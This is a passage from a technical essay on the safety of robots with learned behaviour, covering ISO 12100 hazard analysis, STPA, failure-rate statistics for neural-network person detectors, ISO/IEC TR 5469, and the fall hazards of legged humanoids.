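Until then, an integrator can run the more elaborate filter as ordinary software in front of a certified monitor. In the handover cell, a barrier function could slow the gripper smoothly as it approaches the worker's hand, with the safety-rated speed, force and position limits still active behind it. The barrier function isn't safety-rated, so it can't justify a higher contact speed. It reduces the number of stops, but this benefit disappears if the filter fails or an update makes it worse, so the certified controls must be able to handle the demands of the unfiltered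 policy.

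## Hazard analysis when the behaviour is not written down

Speed monitors and safety filters enforce limits that integrators choose in a risk assessment, where they also look for harms that no limit would prevent. For industrial robots, ISO now leaves the assessment method entirely to ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety. Hartmann and colleagues found that Part 1 of the 2011 robot standard listed six areas for a risk assessment to consider, while the 2025 edition requires only that one be carried out under ISO 12100:2010. ISO also leaves the method to ISO 12100 in Part 2, but it now lists 22 tasks for integrators to consider instead of 10 and adds a separate assessment of contact between robot and person.

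ISO is revising ISO 12100. According to IBF Solutions, a second draft failed in a vote in October 2025. Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) reports that a third went to ballot on 20 July 2026. The scope of the third draft now includes the main safety implications of machine learning (ISO, 2026). The new edition won't automatically apply to robots, because ISO 10218 cites the 2010 edition by date, and a dated reference covers only the edition it names. The five basic steps are the same in both editions.

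### The five steps of ISO 12100

The designer begins by setting the limits of the machine: who will use it, for what, in what space and for how long. ISO's 2025 draft includes the users' age, size, strength, training and dominant hand, and adds limits on the use of artificial intelligence, such as the type of training data. For the handover arm, an integrator might write "hands machined parts of up to 2 kg to a standing adult". This is accurate but omits which way round the arm holds the part. A conventional program would specify that, but a learned policy's behaviour depends on the recordings, so the integrator needs to know what they covered. If every worker in them was right-handed, nobody knows how the arm will approach a left-handed one.

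The limits include intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under ISO's definitions, which Certifico reproduces, intended use means following the instructions, and foreseeable misuse means using the machine in a way the designer didn't intend but could readily predict from human behaviour. Both definitions concern what people do. If the arm finds an unexpected way to hand over a part, the worker is still using it as intended, so the integrator has to look for the hazard in normal operation.

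Next, the designer identifies hazards by reviewing everything people do at the machine, from teaching and feeding it to clearing jams and cleaning. Each task is again something a person does, so the integrator can list "take the part from the gripper" without knowing when the gripper will open. Even a full description of the robot's motion wouldn't determine which hazards arise. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) analysed recordings of industrial work and found that identical scenarios could lead to different hazards depending on how the person behaved.

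The designer then estimates each risk from the severity of the harm and its probability. The probability depends on people's exposure, how often the hazardous event occurs, and whether people can avoid the harm. ISO suggests reliability data, accident history and comparisons with similar machines as evidence of how often the event occurs. A newly trained policy has no accident history, and ISO warns that an absence of accidents doesn't show low risk. Comparisons are valid only if the machines have comparable designs, uses and hazards, which is hard to show for two policies, even on identical arms.

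In the fourth step, the designer evaluates whether the remaining risk is tolerable. If it isn't, the designer reduces it in the fifth step, giving inherently safe design priority over guards and user information. Retraining the policy with a better reward may not qualify for that priority, even though ISO's definition of inherently safe design includes changes to a machine's operating characteristics. ISO puts such measures first because, like rounding an edge, they are likely to remain effective, and a habit that the policy learned in one round of training may disappear in the next.

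### Harm without a fault

ISO defines a fault as an inability to perform as required because of an internal state. A fault may result from a failure, such as a broken sensor, or from a mistake in specification or design. Whether a wrong objective counts as a fault therefore depends on the requirements. Suppose the handover policy opens the gripper half a second early because workers preferred recordings with an easy release. Every component works, and the policy does what its training rewarded. The policy has a fault if the specification requires a firm grip before release, but not if it only requires the robot to hand over parts.

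ISO's 2025 draft has new wording on machine learning that lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour" among the causes of malfunction, alongside software errors and power disturbances. The third draft keeps it in the same clause. This wording doesn't cover a policy that the developer froze before installation, because that policy no longer evolves. Designers must also identify hazards in normal operation, so the procedure still covers a frozen policy with a bad objective. But an analyst who looks for AI problems only under "malfunction" would miss this hazard.

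ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO/TR 22100-5, 2021) found the ISO 12100 procedure sufficient for machine learning within set limits. In its example of a factory truck that chooses its own routes, ISO notes that even brake wear is only partly predictable, but the risk estimate and proposed measures cover only collisions. The example supports the conclusion for collisions but doesn't consider other hazards, such as the truck parking across a fire exit.

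Road vehicle standards treat the two problems separately. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from insufficiencies in the intended function or its implementation. These insufficiencies may be incomplete requirements or technical limitations. In the handover cell, the lack of a rule about sharp edges would be an incomplete requirement, and the camera's inability to tell a sleeve from the bench would be a technical limitation.

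Under ISO 21448, engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes the work as reducing the risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios by analysing, modifying and testing the function. Engineers can change the design to address known hazards, but they have to search for unknown ones first. An integrator could search for unknown hazards in the handover policy by varying the part, the grip, the worker's position and the hand the worker reaches with. Thirty parts, six grips, ten positions and two hands already make 3,600 combinations, so most of the search would have to take place in simulation.

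The review also notes that there are no standardised conditions for specifying the intended functionality. This is a particular problem for learned rewards, which developers often use because nobody could write down what good behaviour is. The integrator can still write down what the robot must not do, such as release a part that nobody is holding. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* adds that operation must be prevented outside the conditions for which the system is safe, and that this responsibility falls to the autonomous system by default. In a handover cell, the feeder could reject any part that the risk assessment didn't cover. ISO 21448 is a road-vehicle standard, so a robot integrator would be borrowing its method.

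### Four harms that respect every speed and force limit

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes a hazard record that lists the person or object at risk, the triggering conditions, the observable signals and the severity. The table uses a shorter version of this record for the handover arm, on the assumption that the safety controls work perfectly and the arm never exceeds its speed and force limits.

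| Harm | Possible cause in the learned reward | Measures | Does the safety envelope help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm offers a sharp part edge first, and the worker's hand closes on the edge | The recordings showed only blunt parts, or raters couldn't see the edge | Smooth or cover the edge; use a feeder that allows only one grip; provide gloves as a backup | Hardly, because the worker supplies the force |
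| The gripper opens too early, and the part falls on a foot | Raters felt every tug but rarely experienced a drop | Block release until a sensor detects a firm grip; hand over above a tray; require safety shoes | Only if control of the release is a safety function |
| The arm reaches across the bench and pins a loose sleeve | The reward favours short reaches and includes nothing about clothing | Keep a gap between arm and bench; require close-fitting sleeves | Yes, if position limits maintain the gap |
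| The arm presents each part as soon as the last one is gone, and the worker hurries | Raters liked quick handovers in short clips, which don't show fatigue | Let the worker request each part; set a minimum interval | No, because a speed limit doesn't lengthen pauses |

The relevant limit for the sharp part is pressure, which the arm's safety controls don't measure. If the edge touches the back of the hand over an area of 0.01 cm², a force of about 2 N reaches the clamping limit of 190 N/cm² from the contact tables. No practical force monitor could stop a 20 kg arm at 2 N, and stopping the arm wouldn't help if the worker's own grip caused the cut.

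A speed limit on the arm may do little to reduce the harm from an early release. A 2 kg part that falls 1 m lands at 4.4 m/s with almost 20 J of energy. The safety controls limit only the energy of the arm, which has an effective mass of 12 kg and carries less than 0.4 J at 250 mm/s, about a fiftieth of the energy of the falling part. Handing over the part 10 cm above a tray would cut the energy of the fall to 2 J. Safety shoes are a weaker measure, because ISO tells designers to allow for the relatively low reliability of personal protective equipment.

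In the third case, the arm might press the worker's sleeve against the bench with 100 N, which is below the 140 N clamping limit for a hand. If the coefficient of friction is 0.5 on each side of the cloth, the worker needs about 100 N to pull free and could fall backwards when the cloth gives way, even though nothing has pressed on their skin. A position limit in the safety envelope can prevent this by keeping the arm and its load far enough above the bench, but only if the integrator considered trapped sleeves when setting it.

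A robot arm can rush a worker without any change in its measured speeds or contact forces. If the arm shortens its pause so that a cycle takes 10 s instead of 12, the worker handles 360 parts an hour instead of 300. At 2 kg each, that is 720 kg an hour instead of 600.

None of these hazards is new. The ISO 12100 draft covers sharp edges, falling objects and openings that trap clothing, and advises against tying a worker's rhythm to an automatic cycle. An engineer who finds one of these hazards in a programmed arm can often correct the program and check the result. With a learned policy, the engineer may have to collect new data, retrain and test again, and the retrained policy may reintroduce another of the four. Physical measures also need checking, since ISO requires designers to look for hazards that a measure introduces. For example, if the release sensor requires too strong a pull, it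 may protect the worker's foot but injure the wrist.

### Analysing commands instead of broken parts

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure to control the whole system that can occur even when every component works. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control loops, identify commands that could be unsafe, work out why such commands might occur, and derive safety requirements.

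To find unsafe commands, they consider four ways in which each command could go wrong. For the command to open the handover arm's gripper, these could be:

- The gripper stays closed when the worker has a firm hold, and the worker strains a wrist.
- It opens when no hand is there, and the part falls.
- It opens before the worker's grip is firm, and the part slips.
- It stops opening halfway, and the part catches and drags the worker's hand along.

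For a hand-written program, the analyst would then examine the condition that triggers the opening. A learned policy may contain no such condition in readable form, but the analyst can add the training process to the diagram. Raters' answers shape the reward, which shapes the policy, and information may be missing at either step. If the analyst finds that raters never saw a drop, the developers have a specific gap to correct.

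In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA for policies trained with a reward. They argue that fault trees and similar methods rely on separate modules, such as perception and path planning, which a policy trained as one network lacks. Ordinary STPA is also hard to apply, because analysts can't isolate the decisions behind individual commands. The researchers therefore divided the mission into phases and tested each phase under disturbances.

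Researchers tried this on a simulated delivery drone that had to stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles. After 20 million training steps, they tested it on flights past a tree.

| Wind speed | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90 per cent. The researchers attributed most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres that were too strong or too weak. With one tree and no wind, every flight succeeded, but the drone came within 0.25 m of the tree. For this phase, the researchers used a separate penalty for flying too close instead of the full training reward. Integrators could similarly judge handovers by measures not used to fit the reward, such as the height of the part at release.

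Senczyszyn and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s. The drone had broken the separation rule in still air, and its 95 per cent success rate at 4.5 m/s apparently comes from only 20 flights. A drone that fails one flight in five would still succeed in at least 19 of 20 flights about 7 per cent of the time. They then planned more training in wind and a penalty for flying too close, but left the results for later work. They compared their method with ordinary performance tests, so the study doesn't show how many more hazards the method finds than a conventional hazard analysis would.

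*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports a hazard analysis of a physical robot. The robot has two arms and holds patients with limited upper-body strength in position during a breast X-ray, when staff have to keep away from the radiation. Clinicians, engineers and patient representatives described the procedure together. The team then went through it with five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. For "early", for instance, they considered what would happen if the robot moved before the patient was ready. They used STPA to analyse the interactions between the robot and its users.

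Many of the hazards Stefanakos and colleagues found came from poor timing, premature actions and people misunderstanding the robot's state, rather than from broken components. They note that fault trees and failure-mode analysis, which start from component failures, are less suited to finding such hazards. They responded with requirements that made safety depend less on people acting at the right moment. Their robot uses a force controller that follows posture targets rather than a policy trained on a learned reward. The study therefore shows that a robot in close contact with people can be hazardous without a fault, whether or not it learned its behaviour. An early release in the handover cell is the same type of hazard.

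The guide-word method also depends on the finished robot matching the design the team analysed. Every retraining may weaken that match, and repeating the analysis takes time. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes three analysts who met regularly from February to August 2023 to complete two STPA studies of reward-trained systems, including an insulin-dose controller. A developer who retrains a policy every week can't repeat an analysis of that length after each retraining.

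Some of the search for hazards can be automated. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) notes that safety analysts often rely on expert judgement and simple checklists, and uses reinforcement learning to look for hazards around a simulated mobile robot. Such a search can run again after each update. But a person still has to define what counts as a hazard, and the search cannot find a trapped sleeve if the simulator does not model clothing.

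### Assessing tasks that the robot learns later

*Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) pointed out a conflict between the draft of ISO's 2016 specification for collaborative robots and robots that learn from demonstration. The draft required the hardware, software, workplace and task to be in their finished form before the assessment. The approach also assumed that engineers could predict every hazardous condition. But a worker who teaches a robot a new task on the factory floor creates that task after the assessment.

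Eder and colleagues add that a safe demonstration doesn't guarantee a safe result. They cite a 1997 experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum by watching a person. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the person's because its structure and grip were different. An assessment of the demonstration might therefore not hold for the learned motion.

One proposal was to do part of the assessment while the robot is working. Engineers would state the safety requirements formally, and a monitor would check the robot's behaviour against them. The monitor would need to check only what the robot was about to do, rather than everything it might ever do. Thumm and Althoff's shield later did this for collisions. Developers have also avoided part of the problem by freezing policies before installation, which makes the policy a finished task program, although still one that nobody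 can read.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) applies the idea to robots that take written commands. Before the robot plans a task, a language model examines the command for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, categories adapted from ISO 12100 and ISO 13482, the standard for personal-care robots. It makes 12 checks, one for each category as it applies to the task, the surroundings and the user. If the command passes, the system sets conditions that a monitor checks while the robot works.

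A new task now receives its own hazard analysis, which addresses a gap that Eder and colleagues identified. The analysis works best for hazards that are apparent from the command, such as an instruction to mix two cleaning products. But nothing in the command "hand me the bracket" indicates that the policy tends to offer brackets edge first. To catch that, the monitor would need a condition about the bracket's orientation and a sensor that can measure it.

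### When the objective can stay out of the risk assessment

One view is that an integrator who has bounded the worst case can ignore the objective. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) recognises the arrangement behind this view, in which non-AI safety functions protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on predicting the policy. If contact is tolerable at the highest permitted speed, in the worst pose and with the heaviest load, it doesn't matter whether the policy moves that way by accident or because doing so increases its reward. The same applies to ISO's laser cutter behind its guards.

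The opposing view is that the objective belongs in the risk assessment because it determines what the robot does within its limits. The examples of the falling part and the hurried worker support this view. The objective also affects the estimated probability of harm, since a reward that favours handovers close to the body increases people's exposure even if the limits stay the same.

The integrator can decide between these views for each hazard by assuming that the policy will produce the worst behaviour the cell allows. The monitored limits may already make a collision with the worker's chest tolerable. They don't do this for an early release, because the policy could open the gripper high above the worker's foot. The integrator can then change the cell so that the gripper passes only over a tray, or examine the reward and test when the policy releases the part.

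Bounding the worst case makes the cell less useful. If the integrator assumes that the arm may present any edge at any time, the cell can handle only parts with safe edges. A timer that enforces 12 s between handovers limits the worker to 300 parts an hour under any reward function, but it also holds back a worker who would happily go faster for a few minutes. Some harms may have no practical bound. For example, the way the arm approaches might startle workers, and no safety-rated sensor measures that.

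For harms that physical bounds don't prevent, the integrator needs to know which situations the training data covered, what the raters could see, and how the policy behaved in tests aimed at each hazard. The integrator has to collect this evidence again after retraining, but a physical bound such as a tray or a timer keeps working as long as the new policy can't bypass it. If the developers expect to update the robot often, this is a good reason to pay for physical bounds wherever the work allows them.

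## When a learned component is itself needed for safety

A speed monitor can protect the worker without help from the policy because conventional parts enforce the limit and the arm is safe once it has stopped. This arrangement doesn't fit robots whose safety controls rely on a neural network to locate people, or legged robots that balance with a learned controller and fall over without power. In both cases, a mistake by the learned component can injure someone even though every conventional part works.

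### Learned detectors in the safety chain

A robot must locate people to keep its distance from them. A laser scanner detects that something has crossed its beam, usually in one horizontal plane, but it can't distinguish a leg from a cart. A learned detector, which is a neural network trained on labelled images to find people, can tell a person from a pallet and locate a head or a hand.

In June 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, a set of hardware and software for building such detectors into safety systems. One of its examples is a driverless forklift that loads a trailer. The forklift's own sensors mistake the cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. Cameras in the building get round the problem as follows:

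1. A neural network tracks people and vehicles in the camera images and reports events, such as a person entering the loading area.
2. A second program combines reports from several cameras and discards any that are too uncertain or too old.
3. A decision program on a separate safety processor mutes the forklift's onboard safety system while the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area. It reactivates the system when somebody enters.
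4. A monitor looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data. If it finds a problem, the decision program falls back on the onboard system.

TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, has inspected this safety concept. NVIDIA concludes that the concept gives more reliable coverage than onboard sensors alone, but supports the claim with a description of the design, not a measured failure rate.

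A detector backed by a certified scanner doesn't have to be very reliable, but in the trailer the detector can also remove protection. If the network misses a person in the loading area, the onboard system stays muted. The threshold in the second step has a similar drawback, because a setting that suppresses false alarms may also suppress a correct but low-confidence detection.

The fallback helps only when the monitor detects a problem. Suppose the network misses a person once in 1,000 hours. To bring the rate of uncaught misses below one in a million hours, the monitor would have to catch more than 99.9 per cent of them. The monitor checks for unusual images, but the network can also miss a person in an ordinary image.

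### What it takes to show a failure rate

A safety function at PL d may fail dangerously between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ times an hour. For a conventional circuit, engineers calculate this rate from component data. Suppose one channel of a stop circuit runs for 30 years on average before it fails dangerously. Its rate is 1/(30 × 8,760), or 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is too high for PL d. If the designer adds a second channel and tests both every 24 hours, the function fails only if both channels fail between one test and the next. For independent failures, this happens about (3.8 × 10⁻⁶)² × 24, or 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, times an hour. Shared causes such as overheating contribute more to the failure rate. If 2 per cent of failures disable both channels at once, the rate is about 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, still well within the limit.

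No manufacturer can look up how often a trained network will overlook a person, so the obvious alternative is to run the detector and count its failures. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is exp(−λT). Testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ once this probability has fallen to 5 per cent:

exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3 and T ≈ 3/λ

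Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, T is 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would complete that in 125 days. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

| Failure-free hours | How long it takes | Rate shown with 95% confidence | Matching Performance Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 1,000 robots for 2.7 days | below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | a |
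| 720,000 | 1,000 robots for 30 days | below 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | b |
| 3 million | 1,000 robots for 125 days | below 10⁻⁶ | d |
| 30 million | 1,000 robots for 3.4 years | below 10⁻⁷ | e |

The first row is the total operating time that Agility Robotics, the American maker of the two-legged robot Digit, had logged by September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Those robots worked behind barriers, so their hours are weak evidence of how a detector would perform with people nearby. Even if all those hours had been relevant and free of dangerous failures, they would support only the lowest level.

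The count restarts with each new model, so a company with 1,000 robots that replaces its detector every month never gets past the second row. Developers can argue that a small update leaves most of the old evidence intact, but they would have to support that argument separately, because retraining can change a network's output on images unrelated to the new data.

The test hours must also resemble later use. If people were near the robots for 2 per cent of the test but are near them for 20 per cent of the time at a new site, the detector has ten times as many chances per hour to miss someone. A rate of 10⁻⁶ misses per hour in the test could become 10⁻⁵ at the site.

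Standards don't require anyone to prove PL d by testing alone, and nobody does for conventional equipment. Testing alone would take 3 million hours for a learned detector, so reaching PL d would depend heavily on other evidence, such as a second sensor or an analysis of the network's weaknesses.

### Why test accuracy is a different quantity

Developers usually report how a detector performs on a test set of labelled images kept out of training. The result is a share of images, whereas a Performance Level refers to failures per hour of operation. To convert one into the other, an engineer needs to know how many people the robot meets, how many images it takes of each person, and whether misses happen one at a time or several in a row.

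Suppose a camera takes ten images a second and the detector finds the person in 99.9 per cent of them. With someone always in view, it misses the person in 36 images an hour. A single miss delays a stop by only a tenth of a second. If three misses in a row are dangerous and misses are independent, the rate of dangerous failures is about 0.001³ × 36,000 = 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

A second detector finds people in 99.99 per cent of images, but its misses are concentrated. It never recognises a worker crouching behind a pallet, which happens in one encounter in 10,000. At ten encounters an hour, it fails dangerously 10⁻³ times an hour. It makes a tenth as many errors on the test set as the first detector but fails dangerously almost 30 times as often.

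The detector must also locate the person accurately. If it places somebody half a metre too far away, the error uses up almost half of the 1.09 m in the earlier SSM example, and the detection may still count as correct on the test set. For a scanner, the formula's allowance for measurement error comes from the specification, but a neural network has no comparable maximum error.

Omron's *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?*, a white paper from a maker of automation equipment, also points out that functional safety calculations assume a constant probability of failure during a machine's working life. But a network's error rate changes with what its cameras see, so a test samples that rate at only one moment. New uniforms, a different season's daylight or a rearranged shop floor could raise the error rate without any part breaking. The same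 problem affects the rule of three, which assumes a constant rate.

The calculated failure rate mainly concerns hardware that breaks at random, so it is a poor match for the way a learned network fails. When a network overlooks a crouching worker, the error comes from its training, and it will overlook the same worker again in the same pose. This is more like the technical limitations that road-vehicle engineers handle under ISO 21448 than like a broken relay.

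### What the functional safety standards say about AI

IEC 62061 builds on IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence among software techniques only as a means of correcting faults. It makes no recommendation for or against this use at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 (comparable to PL d) and above. Developers may still use a technique marked this way, but they must justify it to the assessor. The entry is older than modern image recognition and doesn't address networks that detect people.

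More detailed guidance came with ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469. Besides conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, it covers AI inside a safety function and AI as a tool for designing one. It sorts each use in two ways. The technology class describes how well engineers can assess the AI:

- Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards.
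- Existing standards aren't sufficient for Class II, but developers can name the properties the AI needs and find additional methods to show that it has them.
- For Class III, nobody knows a set of methods that would be sufficient.

A short decision tree that an engineer can read would probably be in Class I, and a frozen network that detects people would probably be in Class II. A network that keeps learning while it is used to protect people could well be in Class III.

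The usage level describes what the AI does. The right-hand column of the table applies the levels to robot cells.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make decisions automatically | A camera network that decides when the robot must stop |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but can't make decisions automatically | A network that tells a technician about a worn brake |
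| B1 | Helps only with development and can make decisions automatically | A program that sets the size of a protective field |
| B2 | Helps only with development and can't make decisions automatically | A program that recommends a field for an engineer to review |
| C | Remains outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A policy that triggers the speed monitor every few seconds |
| D | Remains outside and can't affect it | A policy whose demands the safety controls can always handle |

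The handover policy belongs in C or D, depending on how often it runs into its limits. A detector that supplies distances for SSM belongs in A1, which requires the strongest evidence. The forklift's camera system also belongs in A1 because its decision program, though conventional, acts on the network's output.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance, not requirements. One part of its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements, and ISO/IEC registered that part as a project in May 2024. BSI describes the scope as unchanged, with specific details on machine learning and general considerations on security threats. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In June, NVIDIA still described the specification as upcoming. Until it is published, a developer can follow TR 5469 and argue the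 case with an assessor, but has no agreed list of requirements to meet.

### For and against learned safety functions

The best argument for learned detectors is that they detect things conventional safety sensors don't. In the handover cell, the integrator had to lower the gripper's maximum height or slow the arm because no safety-rated sensor could locate the worker's head. A camera that recognised a leaning worker 99 times out of 100 would still be far from PL d, but it would leave only 1% of these situations uncovered. If a certifier rejected the detector and the integrator left it out, the worker would be worse off.

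This argument supports installing the detector as ordinary software and leaving the certified limits unchanged, which the integrator can already do. It is a weaker reason for letting the detector relax those limits. An integrator who raised the limits because the camera detects heads would expose the worker's face to the higher limits in one lean out of 100.

Redundancy can narrow the gap if the sensors fail for different reasons. Suppose two detectors each miss one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. If a tenth of the misses are common to both, that figure rises to about one in 10,000. Two networks trained on the same photographs will probably miss many of the same people, while a camera and a radar have fewer misses in common. Fraunhofer IPA's *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a German guide to the safety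 of humanoid robots, recommends using several sensors and fusing their data.

Omron is sceptical even of redundancy. Engineers usually detect a fault by giving two channels the same input and comparing the outputs. Omron argues that this doesn't work for AI, because its outputs can differ by chance and nobody can locate a fault in a network's hidden layers. It therefore wants AI kept to functions that don't affect safety. The claim about chance differences is too broad, because engineers can make a frozen network give the same output for the same input every time. If two processors run that network and one breaks, their outputs will differ. But if the network fails to recognise a person, both processors will give the same wrong output, so the comparison detects broken hardware but misses the more worrying error.

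The same limitation applies to safety-rated computers. NVIDIA's IGX Thor module has a separate safety processor with its own power and clock, which the company describes as capable of SIL 3. This protects the system against chip faults and interference from other programs, but it doesn't make the network better at recognising a crouching worker.

Supporters also point to monitoring after installation. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says developers using AI in safety functions should measure its performance, including how well the system detects the AI's failures. They should also watch installed systems for weak performance and unfamiliar conditions. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports that Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit goes further and wants robots to learn continuously from every failure.

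Such a loop should improve the detector over time, but it conflicts with the demand for a long failure-free record, because each improvement produces a new model without one. Developers could collect failures continuously but release updates rarely. They could also use the detector only to add caution, so that a bad update causes unnecessary stops or loses a benefit that nobody relied on. Letting a learned detector switch off other protection will require much better evidence than developers have published so far.

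### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Even with a perfect person detector, the designers of a two-legged robot must still decide what it should do after detecting someone. Machine designers distinguish three stop categories, which are unrelated to the design categories of ISO 13849-1.

| Stop category | What happens | Arm with brakes, bolted to the floor | Robot on two legs |
|---|---|---|---|
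| 0 | The power goes off at once | The brakes hold it | It falls |
| 1 | The controls bring the machine to a stop, then cut the power | It comes to rest | It needs to reach a posture it can hold without power |
| 2 | The controls stop the machine and leave the power on | It holds its position | It has to keep balancing |

The third generation of Agility's Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but this created a new risk because the robot fell whenever it lost contact with the controller. Agility later put a safety controller on board and introduced a Category 1 stop. After someone presses the stop button, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains. All the Digits Agility had sent to customers still worked behind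 barriers.

Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard controller provides safety functions at PL d. The controller can therefore request a stop very reliably, but the legs have to carry it out. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes a learned model that controls the robot's whole body. If that model also balances the robot during a stop, the controller's PL d rating covers the stop request but not the neural network's execution of it, which is an example of the "fail-passive gap".

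Fraunhofer IPA lists unstable movement, loss of balance and an empty battery as reasons why a humanoid might fall on someone. Its researchers measured collisions with a Unitree G1, a humanoid that is 1.32 m tall and weighs 35 kg. When the G1 walked into the measuring device at about 1 m/s, the peak force averaged about 530 N in the hardest type of collision. The limit for a brief impact on a person's abdomen is 220 N. A downward blow with the hand produced about 190 N at normal speed and about 500 N when the movement took half the time.

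A fall releases much more energy than a handover arm carries. If the G1 toppled like a rigid pole of even thickness, its head would reach the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.32), or about 6.2 m/s, and the fall would release about 227 J, compared with less than 0.4 J in the handover arm at 250 mm/s. These figures are rough, because a real humanoid bends as it falls and may catch itself. Limiting motor speed would not remove the energy, because gravity supplies it. Fraunhofer IPA expects that larger and heavier humanoids could cause irreversible injuries.

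The separation distance must also include the robot's height. Adding 1.32 m to the 1.09 m from the SSM example gives about 2.4 m, and more may be needed because the person can keep walking while the robot topples. If a factory can keep everyone that far away, it has little need for a robot that shares aisles with people.

Controlled descent avoids part of this problem. The robot lowers itself until it can no longer topple, then cuts its power. Digit 5, which Agility presented in September 2026, stops or sits down when it detects a person too close. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Digit 5 dropping to its knees as somebody comes round a corner.

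The descent has to be very reliable because it happens when people are near. Suppose people trigger one descent an hour and the robot topples in one out of 1,000. It then falls near somebody once every 1,000 hours on average. For falls to stay below 10⁻⁶ per hour, fewer than one descent in a million can end in a fall. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 million descents without a fall.

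Developers can trigger descents as often as they like, whereas testing a detector means waiting for people to behave in unexpected ways. Twenty robots each kneeling every 30 seconds would complete 3 million descents in about 52 days. The trials would have to include slopes, slippery floors, interrupted steps and full loads (about 23 kg for Digit 5). Retraining the balance controller would restart this count too.

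Some designs don't need a learned component to stop safely. A humanoid upper body on a wide, heavy wheeled base stays upright without power, so a conventional stop works. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable and a bigger risk near people than similar robots on wheels. These are strong arguments against using legs in factories with level floors.

### A standard for robots that have to balance

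Existing standards largely don't cover legged factory robots. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the one for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving about, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial settings. Fraunhofer IPA found that designers can carry over some content, including the contact limits from ISO 10218. Rules on emergency stops, handling loads during a stop, and the "safe condition" after a loss of power are much harder to transfer.

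ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. It applies only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and it excludes robots that a person steers continuously. A second part, for integrators, is to follow.

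Drafting began in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, written by a working group participant. By June 2026 the text had reached the committee-draft stage, when national bodies comment before a wider vote. Fraunhofer IPA expected publication in 2028. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a September 2026 review of five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots. None of the five had been published by then, though the new edition of ISO 13482 was awaiting final approval.

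*China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, describes a draft government plan for China to write at least 100 key standards of its own by 2028, on subjects that include safety governance.

Until ISO 25785-1 is finished, makers can borrow from other standards, but Fraunhofer IPA says they must document which requirements they have adopted. A company that chooses its own requirements for falls also decides how hard its robot's test will be. An assessor can challenge the choice, but without a common standard, two assessors may accept quite different evidence.

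### What humanoid certificates cover

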